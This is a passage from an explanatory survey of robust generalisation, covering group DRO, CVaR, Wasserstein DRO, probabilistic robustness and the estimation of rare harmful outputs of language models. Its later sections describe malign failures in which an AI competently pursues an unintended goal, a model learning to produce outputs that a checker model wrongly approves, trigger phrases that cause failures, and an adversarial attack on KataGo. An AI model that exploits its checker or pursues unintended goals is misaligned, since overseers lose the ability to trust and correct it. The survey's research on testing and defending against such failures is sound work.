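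The difference can remain with more varied data. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial training of linear classifiers when at least one such classifier is right on all perturbed training examples. They proved that, with an exponential loss and very small steps, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every perturbed example a margin of at least 1. Coordinate descent, a form of steepest descent, instead minimises the sum of the absolute weights under the same margin constraint.

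Gradient descent can therefore be poorly suited to attacks on every coordinate. Yin and colleagues and Awasthi and colleagues had shown that limiting the sum of absolute weights removes the factor of √d from the robust complexity bound, while limiting the length of the weight vector doesn't. Suppose only k of the d coordinates matter for the label and each input has only k non-zero coordinates. Leaving out constants and a common factor of 1/√n, Tsilivis and colleagues get robust bounds of k√(ln d) + εk for weights with a small absolute sum and k + ε√(kd) for a short weight vector. With k = 4 and d = 10,000, the first bound rises from 12 without an attack to 14 at ε = 0.5, while the second rises from 4 to 104.

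If nearly all coordinates matter for the label but each input has only a few non-zero ones, the bound is better for a weight vector with a small Euclidean norm than for one with a small sum of absolute weights, even under attack. The best bias therefore depends on the data as well as the adversary.

The architecture can change the bias even when the model can represent exactly the same classifiers. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight of a linear classifier with u² − v² and trained u and v by gradient descent. Adversarial training then leads to a different solution. In simulations with 512 inputs, this model and a linear classifier trained by coordinate descent had smaller robust gaps than a linear classifier trained by ordinary gradient descent, although all three generalised about equally well without an attack.

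They also ran adversarial training on deep networks for image classification, where the choice of optimiser affected robustness more as ε increased. No theorem yet describes which of the many exact fits such a network will reach under attack, so the linear results only suggest what might go wrong.

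## What if the worst case is over groups, distributions or a tail?

A robust loss can also take the worst case over how the examples are weighted, instead of over changes to the inputs. It may be the highest average loss among several groups, the average loss over the hardest 1% of examples, or the average loss under a nearby distribution with more hard examples. A network that fits every training example has a low training loss by all three measures, but it can still fail on new examples from a rare group.

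### Definitions

Write P for the data distribution and "loss" for loss(f(x), y).

- The worst-group loss is the highest average loss over a fixed list of groups: max over g of E[ loss | group g ].
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance, is the expected loss over the worst fraction α of cases: min over t of ( t + E[ max(loss − t, 0) ] / α ). The best t is the cut-off between the worst cases and the rest.
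- Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over nearby distributions: max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ loss ]. If D is a divergence, Q gives new weights to the same examples. If D is a Wasserstein distance, Q can also move the examples, at a cost that depends on how far they move.
- The maximum loss is the highest loss on any single training example: max over i of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

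Training on the worst-group loss is also called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), because the worst-group loss is also the highest loss over all mixtures of the groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 18 of 900 examples in one group and on 20 of 100 in another. Its average error is 3.8% and its worst-group error is 20%. CVaR with α = 0.1 is 38%, because the worst 100 examples include all 38 errors. The maximum loss is 1.

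CVaR is at least as high as the loss of any group that makes up a fraction α or more of the data, so a low CVaR ensures a low loss for every such group, even if nobody has identified it. The set of distributions within Kullback–Leibler divergence ln(1/α) of P covers all these groups too, but it also contains less plausible distributions, which raise the worst error in the example to 84%.

With the zero-one loss, an adversary who can only reweight examples puts as much weight as possible on the errors. CVaR is then the average error divided by α, capped at 1, and the worst error over a divergence set also depends only on the average error. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore does best on both. Minimising these losses can select a different model only when errors differ in severity, as with cross-entropy.

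### How many examples determine the estimate

For m groups, one can apply the bound for a finite class of |H| models to each group separately. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's worst-group loss differs from its worst training-group loss by at most

√( (ln|H| + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n_min) )

where n_min is the number of training examples in the smallest group. Adding examples to the other groups doesn't improve this bound.

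The precision of a CVaR estimate depends on the roughly αn examples in the tail. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1 and true cut-off t, the excess max(loss − t, 0) is non-zero in at most a fraction α of cases. Its variance is therefore at most α, and the standard error of its mean is at most √(α/n). CVaR divides this mean by α, so its standard error is at most 1/√(αn). With 100,000 examples and α = 0.001, only about 100 examples lie in the tail, and the standard error can be as large as 0.1, compared with at most 0.0016 for the average loss. For a finite class of models, the gap is of order √(ln|H|/(αn)) when αn is large enough.

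A very small divergence set raises the worst expected loss much less. For a small Kullback–Leibler radius ρ, the worst expected loss is about the average loss plus √(2ρV), where V is the variance of the loss. With n = 50,000 examples, a 10% error rate and ρ = 3/n, the added term is 0.33 percentage points, or about two and a half standard errors. DRO with a radius of order 1/n therefore acts as a mild regulariser, but it doesn't protect small groups.

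The maximum loss is the extreme case, where the tail contains one example. A sample gives little information about the maximum over all possible examples. If a classifier fails on one case in n, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of n examples contains no failures.

### Networks that fit every group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the label.

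- In Waterbirds, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words like "never" usually go with contradiction, but 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and the second sentence still follows.

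By Hoeffding's inequality, a fixed classifier's error rate on 56 examples is within 18 percentage points of its true error rate with 95% probability. With 4,795 examples, that margin shrinks to 2 points.

The networks were the image model ResNet50 and the language model BERT, both already trained on other data. Ordinary training gave average test accuracies of 97.3%, 94.8% and 82.5%, and at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group.

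| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, to convergence | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Average loss, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

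When the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is also close to zero on every training group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. The low test accuracy on the worst group comes from a large generalisation gap in that group. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO and average loss as performing similarly in this case, although group DRO scored 17 points higher on Waterbirds.

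The strong penalty on squared weights was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It stopped the networks from fitting every image, so the two objectives traded off accuracy between groups differently. On Waterbirds, training accuracy on the worst group was only 35.7% with the average loss, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. The penalty also reduced the generalisation gaps, so the difference carried over to test images. A stronger penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by about one to three points.

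Even with the penalty, the Waterbirds network had a generalisation gap of 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.04 for a group of 3,000, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

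### Simpler ways to help small groups

A simpler method is to draw training examples from every group equally often. In a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues found that this gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

Fixed weights can't always replace group DRO. For a convex loss, the DRO solution always minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting of the examples. But Sagawa and colleagues give a non-convex example with two data points where the DRO solution's highest loss is 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a loss of 1 on one of the points. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, raising a group's weight whenever its loss is high.

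Idrissi and colleagues reported in 2021 that balancing the groups, by reweighting examples or discarding some from large groups, did about as well as group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that retraining only a network's last layer on a small balanced dataset was also competitive. This suggests that networks often learn the features the rare group needs in ordinary training, but their last layer relies too much on the misleading clue.

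All these methods need group labels for at least some examples. Weighting can also fail when a network fits its training data exactly. Byrd and Lipton found in 2019 that weighting has little effect on neural networks trained without regularisation.

### The case for the maximum loss

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) argue that fitting every example can be necessary when a few rare cases matter. If rare cases make up a fraction λ of the data, a classifier with an average error of λ may be wrong on all of them. A standard bound would require about d/(λτ) training examples to reduce the error on rare cases to τ, where d is the VC dimension. They prove that far fewer can be enough, because typical examples have already ruled out most classifiers.

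Let d₁ be the VC dimension of the classifiers that have an error of at most τ on typical cases. Suppose that none of these classifiers has an error between τ and c on rare cases. Leaving out constants and the failure probability, the number of examples needed is

d·ln(1/τ)/τ + d₁·ln(1/c)/(cλ)

The paper's example is face detection. A classifier can learn what eyes, noses and mouths look like from typical images, but it may need a picture of a watermelon to learn that an oval with something like eyes isn't necessarily a face. If the only remaining question is which of four features a face must have, d₁ is 4. Suppose each wrong answer fails on at least an eighth of the rare cases, so c = 1/8. With d = 1,000, τ = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the standard bound requires 100 million examples and the new one about 530,000, of which about 530 are rare.

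This need not contradict the advice to stop networks from fitting every example, because the theorem gives a small number only if few classifiers remain once the typical cases are fitted. A large network can fit the typical images and still memorise any labels for the rare ones, so d₁ stays large. Sagawa and colleagues' networks fitted every rare training example and still failed on new ones.

To minimise the maximum loss, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler draw half of the training examples uniformly and half with probabilities that grow for examples the network gets wrong. They trained a network with about 711,000 weights on 28,000 faces and 246,000 other image patches. With their method, the network fitted all the training images after about 30 passes. Ordinary training still had 0.13% training error after 14,000 passes, partly because it rarely drew the examples the network still got wrong. Test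 error was 0.14% for their method and 0.35% for ordinary training, or about 38 and 96 mistakes on the test set.

However, they had first removed every image that an earlier network misclassified, which favours a method sensitive to wrong labels. A single outlier can determine the maximum loss. They suggest letting the learner ignore up to K examples, or training on a random subset small enough to contain no outliers. Both require outliers to be less common than the rare cases that matter.

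### Wasserstein distance

The p-Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far the examples of one must move to form the other. For each way of moving them, we raise the distance each example moves to the power p, average the results and take the p-th root. The p-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value that any way of moving them gives. With p = 1, it is the smallest possible average distance. With p = ∞, it is the largest distance that any example has to move, when the examples are moved so as to keep that largest distance as small as possible.

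For p = ∞, Wasserstein DRO is the same problem as adversarial training, apart from a technicality at the boundary. Each training example can move by at most ε, so the worst distribution has each one at its worst perturbation. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives the formal statement. For the same ε, a smaller p allows more distributions, so the worst-case loss is at least as high.

For p = 1, Wasserstein DRO can reduce to norm regularisation. Take a linear classifier with logistic loss, and let only the inputs move. The loss changes by at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved, so an average movement of ε adds at most ε‖w‖. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to this by moving a tiny share of the examples very far in the worst direction, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. The worst expected loss is therefore

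average loss + ε‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w for Euclidean distance and the sum of its absolute weights if distance means the largest change in any coordinate.

Adversarial training and the 1-Wasserstein loss can give very different values. Suppose every training example has a margin of 5 and ε‖w‖ = 1. The logistic loss is 0.007. Adversarial training lowers every margin to 4, which raises the loss to 0.018, while the 1-Wasserstein loss is 1.007. The adversary needs unlimited space to reach 1.007, so the formula overstates the worst-case loss for images, whose pixel values have fixed limits.

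The formula also shows that this loss generalises exactly as well as average loss. The term ε‖w‖ is the same for the training sample and the true distribution, so it cancels from the generalisation gap. With p = ∞, the extra loss depends on each example's margin, so it doesn't cancel.

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the worst-case loss is at most the average loss + εL, but L is often very large. Chu replaces L with a curve giving the most the loss can rise at any training example when the input moves a given distance. For p = 1, the training loss rises by at most the value at ε of the smallest concave curve above this one. Suppose a classifier makes no errors within distance 0.5 of any training example. Its zero-one loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, but the concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that distance. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case training error is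 therefore at most 2%. The adversary achieves this if it can cause errors on 2% of the examples by moving each of them by 0.5.

Chu also bounds the difference between robust and ordinary Rademacher complexity without the explicit factors of width and depth in Xiao and colleagues' bound. The new bound depends instead on how fast the losses in the class can rise as inputs move, which may increase with depth. A related bound for loss on new data requires ε to shrink only as n^(−1/D) for data in D dimensions. If D is 26, one estimate for CIFAR-10, ε halves at that rate when the number of examples grows 67 million times.

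### Robust overfitting in Wasserstein DRO

Letting the whole distribution move doesn't prevent robust overfitting. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They also tested a new method that perturbs the images by Wasserstein DRO and then gives more weight to those with high loss, within a Kullback–Leibler limit γ. The table shows robust accuracy under a ten-step attack.

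| Training | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.91% | 45.16% | 7.75 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 53.23% | 46.60% | 6.63 |
| Wasserstein DRO with reweighting | 51.95% | 48.58% | 3.36 |

The new method more than halves the drop compared with adversarial training, but it has the lowest peak. It also lowers ordinary accuracy from 84.80% to 83.34%. An earlier method that combines reweighting with adversarial training has a drop of 3.90 points, so most of the improvement probably comes from the reweighting.

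Liu and colleagues prove that, for every model at once, the robust loss on new data is at most the reweighted training loss with a slightly larger movement limit, ε + σ. The guarantee fails with probability at most

e^(−γn) · (4/r)^k

where k is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover all possible examples, and r shrinks with σ. They argue that k is manageable because images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels.

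For CIFAR-10 it is still too large. If σ is one brightness level and distance means the largest change in any pixel value, r is about 0.002 even without counting labels. Almost no two of the 50,000 training photographs would fit in the same ball, so k is at least about 50,000. The bound is then uninformative unless γ is above 7.6, but the experiments used γ = 0.1.

### Between the average and the worst perturbation

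Other losses soften the worst case over changes to a single input. The mildest averages the loss over random perturbations, which makes it the average loss on noisy data, so the ordinary theory applies. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives bounds on this loss's generalisation error that grow as log d with network size d, compared with √d for the robust loss.

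A tilted loss gives more weight to bad perturbations:

(1/t) · ln E[ e^(t·loss) ]

The tilted loss approaches the average as t goes to 0 and the maximum as t grows. If 1% of perturbations cause an error, the tilted zero-one loss is 0.017 at t = 1, 0.54 at t = 10 and 0.95 at t = 100. Divergence DRO uses the same formula over examples, where the worst expected loss within Kullback–Leibler radius ρ is the minimum over t of the tilted loss plus ρ/t.

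Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed probabilistic robustness in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. Like the loss that Raman and colleagues studied, it ignores errors on up to a share ρ of the perturbations. Because this loss is hard to optimise, Robey and colleagues train on CVaR, the average loss over the worst share ρ of random perturbations of each image.

In high dimensions, ignoring even a small fraction of perturbations changes the problem greatly. For a linear classifier on 3,072 inputs, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball, ignoring the worst 1% has the same effect as shrinking the ball's radius by a factor of about 24. Robey and colleagues prove that for two Gaussian classes, when the ignored fraction ρ is fixed above zero, the accuracy lost to robustness vanishes as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs.

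They also construct classes of models for which robust learning needs about log₂(1/ρ) examples, while probabilistically robust learning needs only a constant number. For ρ = 0.001, log₂(1/ρ) is only about 10. Probabilistically robust learning doesn't have this advantage in general, since proper learners still fail on the classes that Raman and colleagues constructed.

The table shows Robey and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

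| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | 99% of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistically robust training | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

*PRBench* compares 229 networks on seven datasets and reaches the opposite conclusion, that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed for it. But it scores only images that a network classifies correctly without a perturbation, and treats Robey and colleagues' inclusion of misclassified images as a possible inconsistency. Under Robey and colleagues' published formula, an image that stays misclassified counts as a failure, so including it doesn't inflate the score.

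The ranking can reverse depending on whether the score covers all test images or only those the network already classifies correctly. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, *PRBench* gives 98.0% for adversarial training and 94.9% for training on uniform noise, counting only correctly classified images. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives about 82% and 89% of all test images. Adversarial training is therefore better at preserving correct answers, but the noise-trained network is right more often overall.

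Noise training also had smaller generalisation gaps than adversarial training. Under random perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel, the gap between training and test accuracy was 11.4 percentage points for adversarial training, 4.8 for noise training and 3.9 for CVaR training. Under a 20-step attack, the gap was 25 points for adversarial training and 0.04 for noise training, but the noise-trained network misclassified almost every attacked image in both sets.

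## What can tests show about the worst case over all inputs?

Every robust loss so far takes the worst case over a set defined in advance. A stronger requirement is that a model never fails badly on any input it may receive. Testing can't establish this for a large model, because there are far too many inputs to try. It can put an upper bound on how often the model fails on inputs like the tested ones, and some methods can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test.

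### What a test without failures allows

If a model fails on a random input with probability p, the chance of no failures in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000. This is 5% when p is about 0.03%. At 95% confidence, a model that passes all 10,000 tests may still have a failure rate of up to 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. For n tests the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Conditional value at risk is just as hard to estimate when the tail is this small.

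The limit also holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, so it doesn't cover inputs that someone chose to cause a failure. If a model fails only when a message contains a particular phrase, random tests will almost certainly miss the phrase, but an attacker who finds it can cause the failure every time.

Very low failure rates matter for widely used systems even without attackers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

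Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe answer one time and a harmful one another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. For the single answer, the model always chose the most likely next token.

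| Model | Single answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers at random, 63% of requests would have at least one flag. But the result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate on that model's answers was at most about one in 50,000, if the errors are spread evenly.

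### Failures that can't be undone

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that average-case guarantees are not enough for powerful systems, because one catastrophic failure could quickly do irreversible damage. He thinks it is probably neither necessary nor possible to rule out every "benign" failure, in which a system behaves erratically or lets an attacker misuse it. In a "malign" failure, the system stays competent but works toward a goal nobody intended. The line between the two isn't sharp, because if a system's model of what people want is slightly wrong, searching for the plan that best fits that model can turn the small error into harm that the system carries out competently.

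Christiano proposes three routes to a worst-case guarantee. One is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that would cause a catastrophe. The adversary may miss some of these inputs. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more, but the remaining failures might still occur in the world. He suggests letting the adversary change some of the model's internal computation directly, so that it can trigger a failure without finding the input that would cause it. But an adversary with too much control could make any model fail.

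A second route is verification, which means proving that no bad input exists. The proof has to be much shorter than a list of all inputs, which would be exponentially long, and large networks are very hard to analyse. Verification also needs a precise definition of a catastrophe, and Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer. However, the proof might then require far more calls to this model than training did. The extra computation could still be acceptable if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the main task takes up most of the network's capacity.

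Existing proofs cover much smaller sets of inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that DensePure, one of the best certified methods at the time, guaranteed the right label for 77.8% of ImageNet images under very small perturbations. The figure fell to 54.6% when the perturbations were three times as large.

The third route is transparency, or looking inside the network. A malign failure takes skill, and a network trained by gradient descent develops a skill only if it uses that skill on the training data. The parts of the network that would cause the failure should therefore also be active on ordinary data, where researchers can study them. But researchers would still need a reason to believe that their tools reveal every serious failure. Christiano also warns that if researchers repeatedly train away the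 failures they understand, the remaining failures may all be beyond their understanding.

### When a low failure rate is enough

If people can notice and repair each failure, the total harm is roughly the number of failures times the harm from each. Average loss then measures the right thing, and a low failure rate can be acceptable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* takes a similar position. It counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if people can trick it into giving away 10% more in a trade. It also accepts attacks that briefly divert most of a system's resources, as long as the damage isn't permanent and the attackers eventually run out of new methods.

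For this reason the FAR.AI essay favours "fault-tolerant" methods, which keep a system safe even when parts of it fail. One such method is to have a second model check the first. If the checker catches 99% of failures, regardless of their cause, then 300,000 failures in a billion uses leave 3,000 undetected. But the checker is also a neural network, and the calculation no longer holds if the same inputs fool both models, or if the first model learns to produce outputs that the second wrongly approves. According to the essay, this risk is high when the checker also supplies the training signal, because training then rewards the first model for exploiting the checker's mistakes.

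Making a checker more capable may not remove the problem. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack also worked against two other strong Go programs. One might have expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because they train to resist an opponent.

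*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, is more cautious about average-case arguments. In fields such as medicine or law, a single error could do substantial harm, and an attacker may be able to force a model into states that are otherwise rare. Some proposed oversight methods come with a proof that a system will be honest in all but a small share ε of cases. The agenda asks whether developers could restrict what the system can do in the remaining cases, which would combine an average-case guarantee with a limit on the worst harm.

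### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling can estimate a small failure rate with far fewer inputs than ordinary random sampling. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and we can draw inputs from another distribution on which it fails half the time. If every failing input is 500,000 times as likely under the new distribution, we count each failure as 1/500,000 and every other input as 0. The average over all the inputs drawn is then an estimate of the original failure rate, one in a million. With 100 inputs, the standard error is about 10% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million inputs to be as accurate. The main difficulty is finding a suitable distribution.

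Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating these probabilities on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were short sequences of independent random tokens, and the rare output was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this happened with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

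Another method doesn't need to find any failing input. It records the network's final internal activations on random inputs and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which points toward the target output. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Its weakness is that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, especially at extreme values.

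Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which penalises underestimates more. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. Nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

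Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate them. Their own method moves toward the rare event in stages, since nine stages with a probability of one tenth each give 10⁻⁹. It had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also draws activations from a fitted distribution, whose tails may be wrong. Which method is better depends on how harmful underestimates are compared with overestimates. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

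In principle, estimating a probability can be much easier than finding an example. Wu and Hilton mention SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits that look random. Finding an input that gives one particular output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability that a random input produces it.

They also suggest using a distribution wide enough to include every input the model could meet after release. A low enough estimate of the failure rate would then be evidence about the worst case. To guarantee that no input fails, however, the method would have to distinguish a failure rate as small as the probability of a single input from zero. If an input consists of 20 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is about 10⁻⁹⁴.

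### Rare answers to a single request

For one fixed request, only the model's answer is random. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer by sampling from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give one. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples. At that rate, the 10,000 ordinary samples they used for comparison would contain only one harmful answer on average, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method is accurate for the rarest cases.

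They also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to defeat the model's safeguards, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A reliable estimate for one wording may therefore be badly wrong for another.

Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of an altered copy. They have it write many answers at once, each with a weight, and pause at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy answers in the likelier groups and drop some in the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, one unfinished answer with weight 0.001 might become ten with weight 0.0001 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. It is correct on average however they form the groups, but poor groups can make it very noisy. For comparison, an estimator that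 returns zero 999 times out of 1,000 and 1,000 times the true value otherwise is also correct on average, but a single run will almost always return zero.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the requests in a small test to the much larger number a model receives in use. For each test request, they compute the probability of a harmful answer, even if no sampled answer was harmful. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict how the maximum will grow with the number of requests.

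Their method assumes that −ln p falls as a power of n, where p is the probability of a harmful answer that only one request in n exceeds. Suppose −ln p is 16 at n = 100 and 8 at n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then halves it, so the forecast is 4 at n = 10,000 and 2 at n = 100,000. This means p rises from about 0.0000001 and 0.0003 in the test to a forecast of 0.02 and then 0.14. A test of 1,000 requests that produced no harmful answers could therefore be used to predict that about one request in 100,000 would produce harm with a probability of about 0.14 or more.

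In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances and computed the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

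The average error was a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale, which is larger than one would expect from the 72%, so some forecasts were far off. Large logarithmic errors matter less when the probabilities are tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller experiment that measured probabilities by repeated sampling, the average logarithmic error was only a factor of 1.5.

The forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and that the test already covers the part of the tail where the power law holds. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses would span six. The method would also miss a failure with a separate cause. If a model fails only when a request contains a trigger found in one request in a million, the ten highest probabilities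 among 1,000 requests will almost certainly show no sign of it. Attackers who adapt to the model can also produce requests unlike any in the test.

### Perturbations absent from training

Adversarial training has a similar limit, because the learner has to know the perturbation set. A linear example shows why robustness to one kind of change need not carry over to another. It uses the earlier inputs x and −x, where x has one strong coordinate of 1 and 100 weak ones of 0.1. Gradient descent and coordinate descent found different classifiers for these inputs. The table gives the worst-case margin of those two classifiers and of a compromise between them. The adversary can either change every coordinate by up to 0.2 or make any change of Euclidean length at most 1.2.

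| Weight on the strong coordinate | Weight on each weak coordinate | Change of 0.2 in each coordinate | Change of length 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The first two classifiers each withstand one adversary and fail against the other. The third withstands both, but its margin against each is smaller than the best classifier's. Training against only one adversary gives no reason to choose the third.

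For images too, the robust accuracies on leaderboards such as RobustBench apply only to the perturbation set in the test. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2019 result by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that making a model more robust under one limit on pixel changes can make it less robust under another limit, or to spatial changes such as rotations. Real attackers can also place a patch on an object or look for unusual photographs. According to the essay, as of 2023 no defence worked against unrestricted changes except on toy problems.

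The set of allowed inputs is harder to define for language models than for image models. An image can be limited to changes of at most ε in each pixel, but no similar number separates a harmless rewording from a different request. Developers instead train on known kinds of attack and hope that the resistance extends to new ones. Wu and Hilton write that resistance to one way of searching for bad inputs generally transfers weakly to others. The FAR.AI essay cites a 2022 experiment in which Ziegler and colleagues still found failures in a language model after substantial adversarial training.

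UK AISI also warns that adversarial training can generalise poorly and reduce performance on harmless inputs. One alternative is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal activations instead of its input text, much as Christiano had suggested. The agenda lists resistance to types of attack not used in training as an open problem for such methods.

Tests on held-out attacks are a fairer measure than tests on familiar ones, but they usually include only a few attack types. If a model resists all of ten types drawn at random from a larger collection, the 95% confidence upper limit on the share of types in that collection that would succeed is 26%. Testing ten thousand examples of each type would not change this figure. Future attacks are also not a random draw, because attackers will look for types that developers didn't test.

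### Consistency on easy questions

Current language models show a gap between average and worst-case performance even on small, harmless changes to easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions involving tasks such as counting objects or following simple rules. The questions were in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues used the answers to estimate its chance of getting all four variants right on four tries each. This estimate is a robust accuracy with a very small perturbation set.

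The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers in a group had to be right, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the average would be 61%. The actual average is higher because errors are concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

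These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed. But most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting the questions, so the selection didn't target those models directly. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original versions right, and nobody measured how consistent they were across variants.

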